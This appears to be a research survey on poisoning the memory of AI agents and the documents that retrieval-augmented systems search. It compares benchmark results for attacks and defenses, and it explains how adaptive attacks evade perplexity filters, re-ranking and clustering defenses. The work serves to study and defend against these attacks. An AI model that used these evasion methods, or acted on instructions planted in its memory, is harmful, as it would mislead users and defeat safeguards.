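*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that follows one planted instruction through many later tasks. It has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The instruction appears once, in the result of a tool call, and the agent then continues with ordinary work. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences within a single field. The last column is for instructions that the researchers optimised for each memory system.

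| Memory system | Written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Followed when retrieved, after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 90% | 23% | 47% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 32% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 30% |

For most systems, the largest drop in attack success came after retrieval. A-Mem gave the agent the planted instruction in 90% of later tasks, but the agent carried it out in only 21%. Graphiti stopped more attacks at retrieval. It stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how people and things are related, and those facts often omit the instruction. Mem0 also stopped many attacks at the writing stage, probably because its fact extraction drops details.

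The low rates in the fourth column only partly reflect resistance, because Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the attacker's goal. In sequences that mixed different fields, A-Mem's agent followed the retrieved instruction in 27% of tasks in the field the attacker targeted and 5% of tasks in other fields. GhostWriter's higher rate comes from tests in which the user's request suited the planted note. An attacker may also need only one success. With optimised instructions, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 71% of A-Mem's sequences and 30% of Graphiti's.

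Retrieval rates fell when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations. In mixed sequences, A-Mem's rate fell from 70% to 38%, and Letta's fell from 56% to 8%. With the memory filled this way, Letta's agent never followed the instruction in a later task.

A poisoned memory is also harder to clean up than a poisoned document collection, where removing a planted passage removes its effect. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, which creates a new memory with the same content. Deleting the original entry would leave that copy in place. With optimised instructions, 63% of A-Mem's poisoned retrievals included at least one such later copy.

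### Similarity and trust

Poisoned memory can do harm because it ranks too highly or because the agent believes it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found both effects with a simple attack that added 360 false notes, worded like questions a user might ask, to a memory benchmark. The notes made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Some errors came from the agent repeating the false notes, and others from the notes displacing genuine evidence. Better ranking could prevent the displacement, but it would not stop the agent from believing a false note that still reached it.

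Some planted entries reach the model without ranking highly. Letta gives its agent a block of core memory with every request. In long mixed sequences, Letta's agent was still following the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while the rate had fallen for the other four systems. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and add the full session it came from, including an instruction planted there. Changing the planted entry's similarity score would not help in either case.

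Zang and colleagues tested defenses at different stages against PipePoison. Without a defense, agents acted on the planted content in 67% to 73% of cases across four setups.

| Defense | Where it acts | Planted content acted on |
|---|---|---|
| General safety filter on incoming text | Writing | 59–63% |
| Language model that looks for memory manipulation | Writing | 51–57% |
| Merging memories that contradict each other | Storage and retrieval | 41–48% |
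| Ranking older memories lower, after 100 sessions on related subjects | Retrieval | 49–59% |
| Marking memories from tools as untrusted | Use | 51–56% |
| Comparing several lines of reasoning | Use | 51–57% |
| Instructing the agent to distrust its memories | Use | 53–61% |

Merging contradictory memories was the most effective defense, and it made the agent less likely both to retrieve poisoned memories and to act on them. Marking memories as untrusted left retrieval almost unchanged, so it helped by changing how the agent treated the memories it read. The attacker had not adapted to any of these defenses, and one who knew about them would probably succeed more often.

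Defenses that block malicious entries before the agent stores them could prevent both kinds of harm, since those entries could then neither rank in retrieval nor influence the agent. But the defenses have to recognise the entries first. Karunanidhi's screening system caught none of the 360 false notes, though it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise notes that planted policies and past experiences are hard to recognise because they look like legitimate ones. It recommends stricter rules on what the agent may store from outside sources, and monitoring stored entries to catch unsafe ones before the agent retrieves them.

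Torres and colleagues built such a defense, AM-Sentry. Its strictest policy scores each candidate memory on criteria including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories. With three of the four language models, this policy cut the share of planted content written to memory to an average of 15%. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, it still admitted 77%. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% on the first three models and to 20% on Llama, with little loss of usefulness. These attackers did not know about the defense either.

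A check at the writing stage can use the whole message and the sender's identity, but it can't account for the other memories the agent will later retrieve alongside it. A separate paper also called *MemPoison*, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), identifies this as a blind spot, because entries that look harmless alone can cause harm in combination. A check at retrieval may have only a short extracted fact to work with, without its context.

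A defense that judges memories without their context can discard legitimate ones. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defenses on ordinary conversations with no attack. One asked a language model to judge each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the original message. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. A similar check at the writing stage blocked 0.4% of messages. Neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points.

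## Re-scoring passages with altered text or a second model

A passage made by HotFlip or GASLITE ranks highly because of particular tokens and one particular encoder. If a defender hides some of the tokens or switches to a different encoder, the passage should lose much of its similarity to the query. A legitimate passage should keep most of its similarity, because many of its words convey the same meaning. Several defenses therefore score each passage again with altered text or a different encoder and demote the ones that score poorly.

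An honest passage may also lose its high score when its text is altered, for instance if the answer sits in one short phrase, and a planted passage may keep its score if the whole text is on topic.

### ProGRank

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for instability in the encoder's gradients. Their method re-ranks a list of candidate passages in four steps:

1. Disturb each passage 20 times. Each run hides a random 10% of the tokens and also switches on the encoder's dropout, which zeroes some of its internal values at random.
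2. In each run $r$, compute $g_r$, the gradient of the query-passage similarity with respect to a small, fixed set of the encoder's parameters (one normalisation layer). The gradient records how the similarity would respond if those parameters changed, but the parameters stay as they are.
3. Measure how much the 20 gradients disagree.
4. Subtract a penalty for disagreement from the passage's original score.

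If a passage's similarity to the query depends on a few tokens, the gradient switches between two patterns based on whether a run hides those tokens. A passage that matches the query through many words should give steadier gradients.

ProGRank measures disagreement with two signals. The consistency $C$ compares the length of the average gradient $\bar g$ with the typical length of the individual ones:

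$$C = \frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lVert g_r \rVert^2}}$$

$C$ equals 1 when all $R$ runs agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The dispersion signal focuses on the worst runs. It computes each run's relative deviation, $d_r = \lVert g_r - \bar g\rVert / \lVert \bar g\rVert$, converts it to a stability score $e^{-4d_r}$ and takes the tenth percentile of those scores. Both signals depend on $d_r$, since $C = 1/\sqrt{1 + \text{average of } d_r^2}$, but the dispersion penalty grows much faster.

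The new score is

$$s' = s - \sigma(s - \mu)\,(P_C + P_D)$$

where $s$ is the original cosine similarity, $P_C = -\ln C$, and $P_D$ is the dispersion penalty, capped at 6. The factor $\sigma(s-\mu)$ is the score gate. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is a high score from the candidate list, roughly the tenth best of 100. The gate is meant to concentrate the penalty on passages that could reach the top-k.

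Suppose an honest passage scores 0.80 and its gradients deviate by 10% in every run, while a planted one scores 0.90 and deviates by 30%. With $\mu = 0.75$, the penalties before gating are about 0.55 and 2.44, and the final scores are 0.52 and −0.41. A modest difference in stability outweighs any realistic difference in similarity. The gate has little effect in this example because cosine scores differ by too little to push $\sigma$ near 0 or 1. Even a passage 0.3 below $\mu$ would receive 43% of its penalty.

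Yin and colleagues tested three gradient-based attacks, including PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG, with three retrievers and three small language models. Without a defense, the attacks had an average answer success rate of 91% on HotpotQA, 76% on Natural Questions and 89% on MS MARCO. With the ProGRank defense, the rate was 0% on all three datasets. Attacks designed to evade ProGRank raised it to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

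These results are strong, but the setting was easy. Each query had only 50 honest passages to rank, and every attack used optimised tokens, which the method is built to catch. Some of the figures may also be based on very few answers. In several tests, ProGRank's accuracy is reported as 0.400 with a standard deviation of 0.516, which is what four correct answers out of ten would give.

Re-ranking took 4.7 seconds per query. On collections with no attack, answer quality fell on HotpotQA (from 0.44 to 0.30 on a word-overlap score) and slightly on MS MARCO, but rose on Natural Questions. Yin and colleagues treat instability as a useful signal but do not assume that every planted passage is unstable.

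### Cutting up and masking passages

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two simpler ways to alter the text. When the system builds its index, RAGPart splits each document into five fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every possible set of three, giving ten vectors per document. The system then runs ten searches, one for each kind of combination, and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

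Averaging dilutes a trigger that occupies one fragment. Suppose a document has five fragments. The one with the trigger scores 0.9 by dot product, and the other four are off topic and score 0.2 each. An average of three fragments that includes the trigger is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.43. A benign document whose fragments all score 0.6 still averages 0.6. Joining the three fragments as text before embedding them works much less well, because the trigger can then dominate the combined embedding.

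The protection depends on how many fragments the attacker controls. If it takes two poisoned fragments to win a search, an attacker with two of the five wins only three of the ten combinations, and a majority vote can exclude the document. With three poisoned fragments, the attacker wins seven. Even with two, exclusion isn't guaranteed, because the system returns several documents and a planted one can be among them without winning the vote.

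RAGMask works at query time. It retrieves more passages than it needs, masks a few neighbouring tokens at a time and measures each passage's similarity to the query again. If masking some tokens lowers the similarity by at least a threshold $\delta$, it removes them permanently. It then ranks the passages by the similarity of their remaining text to the query.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on Natural Questions and a finance collection. The attacker tried to get documents unrelated to the query retrieved by adding HotFlip tokens in one place, scattering them through the text, or copying in the query. In a fourth attack, AdvRAGgen, a language model learned to reword the document so that it would be retrieved without containing a copy of the query. The table gives results for AdvRAGgen on Natural Questions. "Honest search" is the share of queries for which the system retrieved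 at least one relevant document.

| Retriever | Honest search: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | Attack: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defenses stop most of the attacks, but the loss of honest results is too large for many uses. With ANCE, RAGPart fails to find a relevant document for two thirds of the queries that the plain retriever could handle. (RAGMask's honest-search figures carry the label of a one-token mask and its attack figures that of a ten-token mask, so they may come from different settings.)

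Lowering the threshold $\delta$ blocks more attacks but makes honest search worse. On the finance collection, with ten-token masks, $\delta = 0.01$ cut AdvRAGgen's success from 95% to 7% but also cut honest search from 74% to 66%. Raising $\delta$ to 0.05 restored honest search to 73%, but the attack then succeeded 28% of the time. At $\delta = 0.5$, where masking should remove almost nothing, the attack succeeded only 57% of the time, so part of the apparent gain may not come from masking.

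RAGPart needs about ten times as many stored vectors and comparisons. RAGMask needs extra encoder runs for every query. With ten-token masks, a 200-token passage takes 20 extra runs, so 20 candidates of that length take 400 runs.

AdvRAGgen's training rewarded similarity under the retriever but not passing either defense, so it is not an adaptive attack. The scattered HotFlip tokens are closer to one because they put part of the trigger in every fragment, but they succeeded at most 9% of the time. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would require a fragment with an unusually long vector, which an anomaly check could catch. But an attacker could instead write every fragment on the query's topic.

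Nie and colleagues built such an attack, CRCP, for systems that split documents into chunks. It optimises the planted text over many chunk sizes and boundary positions, so that each chunk contains both the topic and the false answer. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk kept a median of 81% of the whole document's similarity to the query, compared with 32% for PoisonedRAG. The same property would weaken any defense that averages fragments, including RAGPart, although CRCP does not target it.

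### Adding keyword search

BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains, so it shares no weights or geometry with a neural encoder. The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised against Contriever never reached BM25's top 20. The researchers also attacked BM25 directly by maximising the average score over groups of queries. This produced text such as "what" repeated 50 times, which also had a success rate of 0%.

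This provides little information about an attacker who knows the target query. Sung and colleagues found that copying the query explained most of the damage that planted text did to BM25's rankings. A passage that opens with the user's question contains every word that BM25 matches on.

Hybrid search combines both scores, after scaling each to run from 0 to 1 for the query at hand:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{embedding score} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{BM25 score}$$

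With $\alpha = 0.5$, hybrid search weights embedding and keyword scores equally, so gibberish that scores 1.0 on embeddings and 0 on keywords gets 0.50, while a legitimate passage with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.85. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid search on 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. Each attack planted two documents, one innocuous and one with harmful instructions, and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. Embedding search alone retrieved both in 38% of 50 attacks. Hybrid search never retrieved both at any of the three values of $\alpha$ tested. Adding query keywords to finished passages did not help the attacker.

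Optimising for both scores from the start helped, and those attacks got both documents retrieved 20% to 44% of the time, depending on $\alpha$. Thornton ran this test on a sample of 2,000 posts, where planted text has less competition, so these rates can't be compared directly with the original 38%.

The paper also reports 0% attack success on a Wikipedia collection, even though both planted documents reached the top five every time, with or without BM25. Thornton counted the attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries and so were not stealthy. A sample of 2,000 encyclopedia articles probably contains few that match a query about bypassing passwords as well as a planted text does, and hybrid search can't help if no legitimate passage fits the query better.

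### A second encoder

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a second encoder in the first layer of a three-layer defense. The system retrieves 50 passages with Contriever, embeds them again with MiniLM and divides them into three clusters. It keeps only the largest cluster, assuming that planted passages will tend to fall outside it. This adds about 13 milliseconds per query.

On Natural Questions, the layer alone, which clustered MiniLM embeddings, cut PoisonedRAG's answer success rate from 67% to 33% when the passages copied the question, and from about 74% to 57% when HotFlip had optimised them. To test whether the change of encoder was responsible, Bin Munir and colleagues also clustered Contriever's own embeddings. Against passages that paraphrased the question, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with Contriever's embeddings and 32% with MiniLM's. On HotpotQA, the rates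 were 53% and 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in attack success seems to have come from the clustering, with little or none from the second encoder.

That comparison used readable paraphrases, which different encoders should score similarly. It did not include HotFlip passages, where a second encoder should help most.

Clustering also discards a lot of legitimate text. In the test with paraphrased questions, the layer removed about 17 of the 50 passages per query. Judging by the published averages, these included about half of the planted passages and a third of the legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate passages were probably of little use, but the defense is still not very selective. It also needs a long list of passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time.

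### Matching token by token

ColBERT keeps one vector per token. For each query token $q_i$, it finds the most similar passage token $p_j$ and adds up these best matches:

$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i^{\top} p_j$$

ColBERT represents a passage with one vector per token, so an attacker has to match several parts of the query instead of moving a single vector. When Zhong and colleagues optimised 50-token passages directly against ColBERT, one passage reached the top 20 for 0.1% of Natural Questions queries, and 50 passages did so for 11.5%. With 250-token passages, the rate for 50 passages rose to 20.1%, perhaps because a longer text can match the words of more queries. Against DPR, which uses one vector per passage, 50 short passages succeeded for 18.8% of queries. ColBERT's advantage was therefore modest, though DPR is fairly resistant for a single-vector retriever.

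Fluent passages transfer better to a second model. SilentRetrieval optimised its passages on Contriever, where they reached the top ten for 84.6% of target queries. When Qian used ColBERTv2 to search a collection containing these passages, they reached the top ten for 61.4%.

Token-level retrievers can also use gradient-based defenses. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) describes a detector that needs only the gradients of the similarity score and a model that predicts masked words. On ColBERTv2, it removed at least 95% of the documents planted in three attacks and reduced search quality by less than 10%.

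### Cross-encoders

Rerankers are often cross-encoders, which read the query and a passage together and can therefore compare individual words across the two texts, which is not possible when each text is embedded separately.

Chunking and reranking together greatly weakened PoisonedRAG, but reranking did far less against SilentRetrieval. The table shows Qian's results on Natural Questions. The adaptive attacker also optimised for the cross-encoder's score and, where the system used BM25, for word overlap.

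| Ranking method | Top-ten retrieval success | Answer success | Retrieval success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 84.6% | 57.5% | – |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 79.2% | 52.3% | – |
| Embeddings, then cross-encoder | 73.2% | 46.8% | 79.4% |
| Embeddings and BM25, then cross-encoder | 67.3% | 41.5% | 71.6% |

The adaptive attack regained about half of what it had lost to the cross-encoder and a quarter of what it had lost to the full combination. Optimising a passage took 42 minutes against the cross-encoder and 51 against the full combination, up from 15, and the text became only slightly less fluent. Planted text still got past the best combination for two thirds of the target queries.

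The cross-encoder in the table has 22 million parameters and adds 120 milliseconds per query. One with 220 million parameters cut retrieval success to 68.4% and added 340 milliseconds. Qian did not run the adaptive attack against the larger models, and the adaptive attacker used a cross-encoder from the same family as the defender's. An attacker who had to guess the defender's model might regain less of the lost retrieval success.

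### Passages that rank highly in every model

Re-scoring should work best against gibberish passages optimized for one model. Zhong and colleagues found that such passages almost never work on another retriever, so a second model should rank them lower.

Re-scoring with a second model is less effective when the attacker optimises against several models at once. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write planted text, using three embedding models to score its output. Training with only one of them mostly helped against systems that used that same model. With all three, retrieval of the planted text was close to perfect even on retrievers not used in training, including E5, BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine. Text that scores well under several different models probably has features that raise its score in most retrievers, such as the words and topic of the query.

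Rerankers give high scores to many of the same features as embedding retrievers. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested the same manipulated passages on an embedding retriever, a reranker and GPT-4o as a relevance judge. Copying the query or its keywords into a passage seldom fooled GPT-4o, but many of the passages that fooled the retriever also fooled the reranker. Some passages with inserted sentences fooled all three.

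A fluent false answer may show no drop in score. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Berlin". Every fragment is on topic, and the words that masking would remove are the ones that would also make a correct answer relevant. They argue that no defense at the retrieval stage can catch such a document unless the retriever learns to tell true answers from false ones, and that the check should happen when the model writes its answer.

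Bin Munir and colleagues encountered this problem on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. One planted passage imitated the genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. MiniLM placed it among the legitimate passages, and the two later layers of the defense also failed to detect it. In the recommended configuration, which uses the third layer only when the first two disagree, 14% of attacks on HotpotQA still succeeded, most of them using passages of this kind.

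## Filters that try to recognise planted passages

Re-scoring lowers the rank of a suspicious passage, while a filter removes it. The filter looks for a property that planted text should have and legitimate text should lack, so it depends on an assumption about how attackers write. Its miss rate is the share of planted passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate passages it removes.

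### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. It assumes that an attacker must make a passage less fluent to increase its embedding similarity. If the language model gave every token in a passage a probability of 1/30, the passage's perplexity would be 30, which is close to the average for genuine passages in Qian's comparison.

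That assumption holds for basic optimisers but not for attackers who plan for the filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any honest passage, so the filter removed no honest text, and it still caught ordinary GASLITE passages. They then tried three changes to the attack. One shortened the trigger from 100 tokens to 10. Another considered only those tokens that GPT-2 ranked in the most likely 1%. The third kept that restriction and also subtracted a penalty from the similarity score:

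$$\mathrm{sim} - \alpha \log \mathrm{PPL}, \qquad \alpha = 0.025$$

For the third version, they trained a GPT-2 model that uses BERT's tokenizer, so the attack could follow the gradients of both terms at once. All three versions kept most of their success against E5 after filtering.

A language model can write planted passages that are more predictable than honest ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured one attack's passages with Llama 2 and found an average perplexity of 12.2 on Natural Questions, compared with 29.0 for honest passages. On a finance collection, the planted passages were also more fluent than the honest ones, so a filter for high perplexity missed them all. Filtering out unusually fluent text instead would have removed the most reliable honest passages.

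Perplexity filters can still catch crude planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 perplexity threshold missed all of PoisonedRAG's published passages, but the same kind of threshold missed only 6.2% of the medical passages they generated from templates.

### Vector length

Another filter removes any passage whose vector is longer than every honest passage's vector. It relies on the retriever ranking by dot product and the attacker exploiting vector length. If the retriever scales all vectors to length one, none is longer than the others, so the filter removes nothing.

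This filter reduced GASLITE's success much more than the perplexity filter did. Ben-Tov and Sharif built a variant that penalises long vectors to evade it, but even that variant succeeded for only 9.6% of queries against the MS MARCO version of Contriever. The older attacks they compared it with succeeded for about 0%.

A cap on the length of a passage's vector also caps its dot-product score. Perplexity is not part of that score, and a fluent passage can have nearly the same embedding as a gibberish one. A fluency requirement therefore makes it harder for an attacker to find a suitable text, but does not limit how high that text can rank.

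### RAGuard

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, combined perplexity with a similarity test. Their filter is called RAGuard, but it is unrelated to the 2026 defense of the same name. It retrieves 15 passages where the system needs five, which brings in more honest text, and splits each passage into two halves, $R_1$ and $R_2$. For each half it computes $f$, the logarithm of the perplexity, and then two scores:

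$$D = f(R_1) - f(R_2), \qquad M = \max\left(f(R_1), f(R_2)\right)$$

The filter removes a passage if $D$ is unusually high or low, if $M$ is unusually high, or if the whole passage is unusually similar to the query. A value is unusually high or low if it falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of values for 1,000 passages sampled from the collection. The filter then sends the five best remaining passages to the language model. Because it applies four of these 2.5% cutoffs, it could remove up to 10% of genuine passages.

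The tests assume that the attacker has joined two dissimilar pieces of text, that at least one piece reads badly, or that the passage matches the query too well. The last assumption is a problem because a legitimate page that answers the exact query also matches it very well.

Cheng and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, and rates of 5.9% and 9.9% on HotpotQA. Splitting the passage lowered the miss rate on Natural Questions, which was 19.0% when they computed perplexity over the whole text.

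Parts of the account are inconsistent. If the similarity threshold came from random passages, about 67,000 of the 2.7 million in the collection would exceed it for any query, almost certainly including all of the top 15. Yet the similarity test alone removed only 4.7% of genuine passages, so the code probably sets the threshold differently. The $D$ test and the similarity test together had a false-positive rate of 40.0%, but adding the $M$ test supposedly reduced it to 2.8%. A passage is removed if it fails any one test, so adding a test can't lower the false-positive rate.

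The paper also proves a lower bound on answer accuracy, but with five passages this bound never exceeds about 3%, whatever the filter's miss rate, so it offers almost no assurance. The bound also assumes that the retriever draws planted passages at random from the collection, although attackers design them to rank highly.

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two attacks meant to evade it, one using passages reworded by GPT-4 and the other using passages rewritten by people. On Natural Questions, the filter missed 4.8% of the GPT-4 passages and 1.7% of the human ones. Neither attack used the filter's scores to revise the text, so these results are little evidence of how RAGuard would perform against an attacker who could.

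### Clues left by the benchmark

A filter can do well in a test by detecting an artifact of how the researchers built the planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses to see how common this was. In eight, the planted passages verifiably contained the target question word for word, because PoisonedRAG's code puts it there. Five used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a fragment repeated up to ten times. Two used passages with neither, and the published material for the remaining six was not enough to tell.

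To measure how much the copied question matters, the researchers deleted it from PoisonedRAG's published Natural Questions passages and changed nothing else. Nearly all of the passages still reached the top ten. The table shows how several filters performed on the edited passages.

| Filter | Missed, question copied | Missed, question deleted | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
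| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Check for the copied question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% |

The filter in the last row is a baseline for comparison rather than a defense. It does little more than check whether a passage contains the question. It caught every planted passage that did, but no longer caught them all once the question was removed. A perfect score on passages that contain the question is therefore no evidence that a filter can detect anything else.

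RAGuard's performance probably dropped because the copied question set off two of its tests at once, by raising similarity to the query and making the two halves of the passage unlike each other. The size of the drop may differ in the original system. Kumar and Sahaym had to write their own version, which already missed far more than the 3.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported. Without public code, they also could not tell whether the original evaluation used passages with the question copied in.

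*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that measures how strongly a language model's attention concentrates on one document. In the paper's evaluation, planted passages had 119 to 162 words and honest ones had exactly 100, so counting words would have separated the two almost perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether the detector relied on length.

Kumar and Sahaym tested this cue on a medical collection in which the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. They padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words from genuine text. TrustRAG's clustering stage missed none of the planted passages before the padding and 82.7% after it. RAGuard still caught them all, but only because shuffled words are hard to predict. When the padding was ordinary sentences, RAGuard missed 51.9%.

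Which clue mattered depended on the collection. For the researchers' own classifier, padding affected the results on medical text and deleting the question had little effect, while the reverse was true on financial text. A researcher who tried only one of the two edits could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the filter relied on the content.

Not every filter relied on these clues. Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code, unmodified, on PoisonedRAG's published passages. Given five planted and five honest passages per query, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they included the question and 98.0% when the question was deleted from them. When it received only the top five passages, as in normal use, the figures were 99.0% and 85.0%. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for each question, which still resemble each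 other after the question is deleted.

The study is small. Each collection had 40 evaluation queries and between 21,000 and 34,000 passages, and the main comparison used only one small encoder, MiniLM, for retrieval. The researchers used their own versions of seven of the defenses and generated most of the planted text from templates. The deletion test provides stronger evidence than the other tests because it used the attack's original passages.

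They also proposed a way to predict when detection will look deceptively easy, using only the share of planted passages that contain the question and how much the passages overlap in length with genuine text. It predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defense. They defend it only as a guide to whole collections, and that use remains a hypothesis because it rests on four collections.

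*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira et al., 2026) proposes an attack that spreads a false message over several documents, each of which looks plausible. Removing accidental clues would not help a per-passage filter detect this attack, because no single passage is bad. Filters that compare passages, for instance by clustering them or looking for contradictions, have more evidence to use.

Early results for a related attack are weak. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted passages meant to mislead only when combined with genuine ones. The attacker's answer appeared for 27 of 311 questions, and the model needed both the planted and the genuine passage in only seven of those. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, there were no such cases.

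### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Many detectors give each passage a suspicion score, which researchers often summarise with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one (ties count as half):

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{planted}} > s_{\text{honest}}\right)$$

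An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. But a filter needs a threshold to decide whether to remove each passage. If planted passages score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest all score below 0.1, the AUROC is 1, but a filter that removes only passages scoring above 0.5 catches none of the planted ones.

Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier. After they padded the medical passages with shuffled words, its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted text. Lowering the threshold until it removed 5% of legitimate passages cut the miss rate to 32.1%. The classifier had learned to score short passages as more suspicious, so the padding pushed the scores of planted passages below the threshold. In a separate run without length as an input, it missed 2.6%.

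RAGuard failed differently in the deletion test. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, which means its score had become much worse at separating planted passages from honest ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Even with the threshold set to remove 5% of honest passages, RAGuard missed 79.6% of the planted ones.

A defender needs examples of a new attack to know that the threshold should move, and may not have them. Results should therefore give the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the system will use. Twelve of the 21 surveyed evaluations omitted the false-positive rate. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the share of retrieved planted documents that it removes and the share of retrieved legitimate documents that it removes, along with attack success and answer accuracy.

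### One percent of a million passages

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its cost depends on how many honest passages the filter checks. Suppose a collection holds a million honest passages and ten planted ones. A filter that catches all ten also removes 10,000 honest passages, so the share of its removals that are correct is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

A person reviewing the removed passages would read about a thousand honest ones for each planted one.

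Now suppose the same filter checks only the top ten passages for a query under attack, and five of them are planted. On average it removes all five and 0.05 legitimate passages, so 99% of its removals are correct. The filter works no better than before, but the retriever has already gathered the planted passages into a small set, because they can do harm only by ranking highly.

Most queries are not under attack, however. If one in 10,000 is, the filter checks 100,000 passages across those queries and removes about 1,000 honest ones along with the five planted ones. Nearly all removals are still mistakes, but the filter removes only about one honest passage for every ten queries, and the next passage in the ranking can often replace it. A filter applied to the whole collection, by contrast, makes the 10,000 passages it removes unavailable for every query until someone restores them.

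Actual false-positive rates can be several times higher than 1%. RAGuard removed 6.5% of legitimate passages in Kumar and Sahaym's test with the question in place. The same errors can also recur. If a filter removes a help page because the page closely matches the question it answers, it will do so every time someone asks that question. Checking at query time also slows each search. RAGuard and the perplexity filter each took about half a second per query on an ordinary desktop processor.

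Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold so that no genuine passage fails, which avoids false positives. But the attacker's text then only has to be less odd than the oddest genuine passage, and a collection of millions of passages is likely to contain some very odd text.

### What answer success rates hide

A lower answer success rate means that fewer answers match what the attacker wanted, not that more answers are correct. In an example from Dahal and Xiong, a model was asked which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship. The attacker wanted "Pongal" and the model answered "Govatsa Dwadashi", so the attack failed, but the correct answer was Sohrai.

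*CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test of PoisonedRAG against a perplexity filter on HotpotQA. The attack succeeded for 65.1% of questions and 10.9% of answers were correct, so at least 24% of answers were neither the attacker's nor the right one.

A filter can also stop an attack by removing nearly every retrieved passage. Kumar and Sahaym found that when PoisonedRAG's passages included the question, the top five results were all planted for 86 of 100 queries, and TrustRAG's filter removed every passage for 84. Removing the planted passages was correct, but it left the model with no evidence to answer from.

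Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system refuse to answer when the gap between the top passages' retrieval scores is unusually large. A refusal counts as a blocked attack. They set the detector to refuse about 1% of ordinary queries. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's text. With five planted passages per question, it stopped none of the 96 such answers. A single planted passage scores well above the legitimate ones, but five filled the whole top five, so there were no legitimate scores among them to create a gap.

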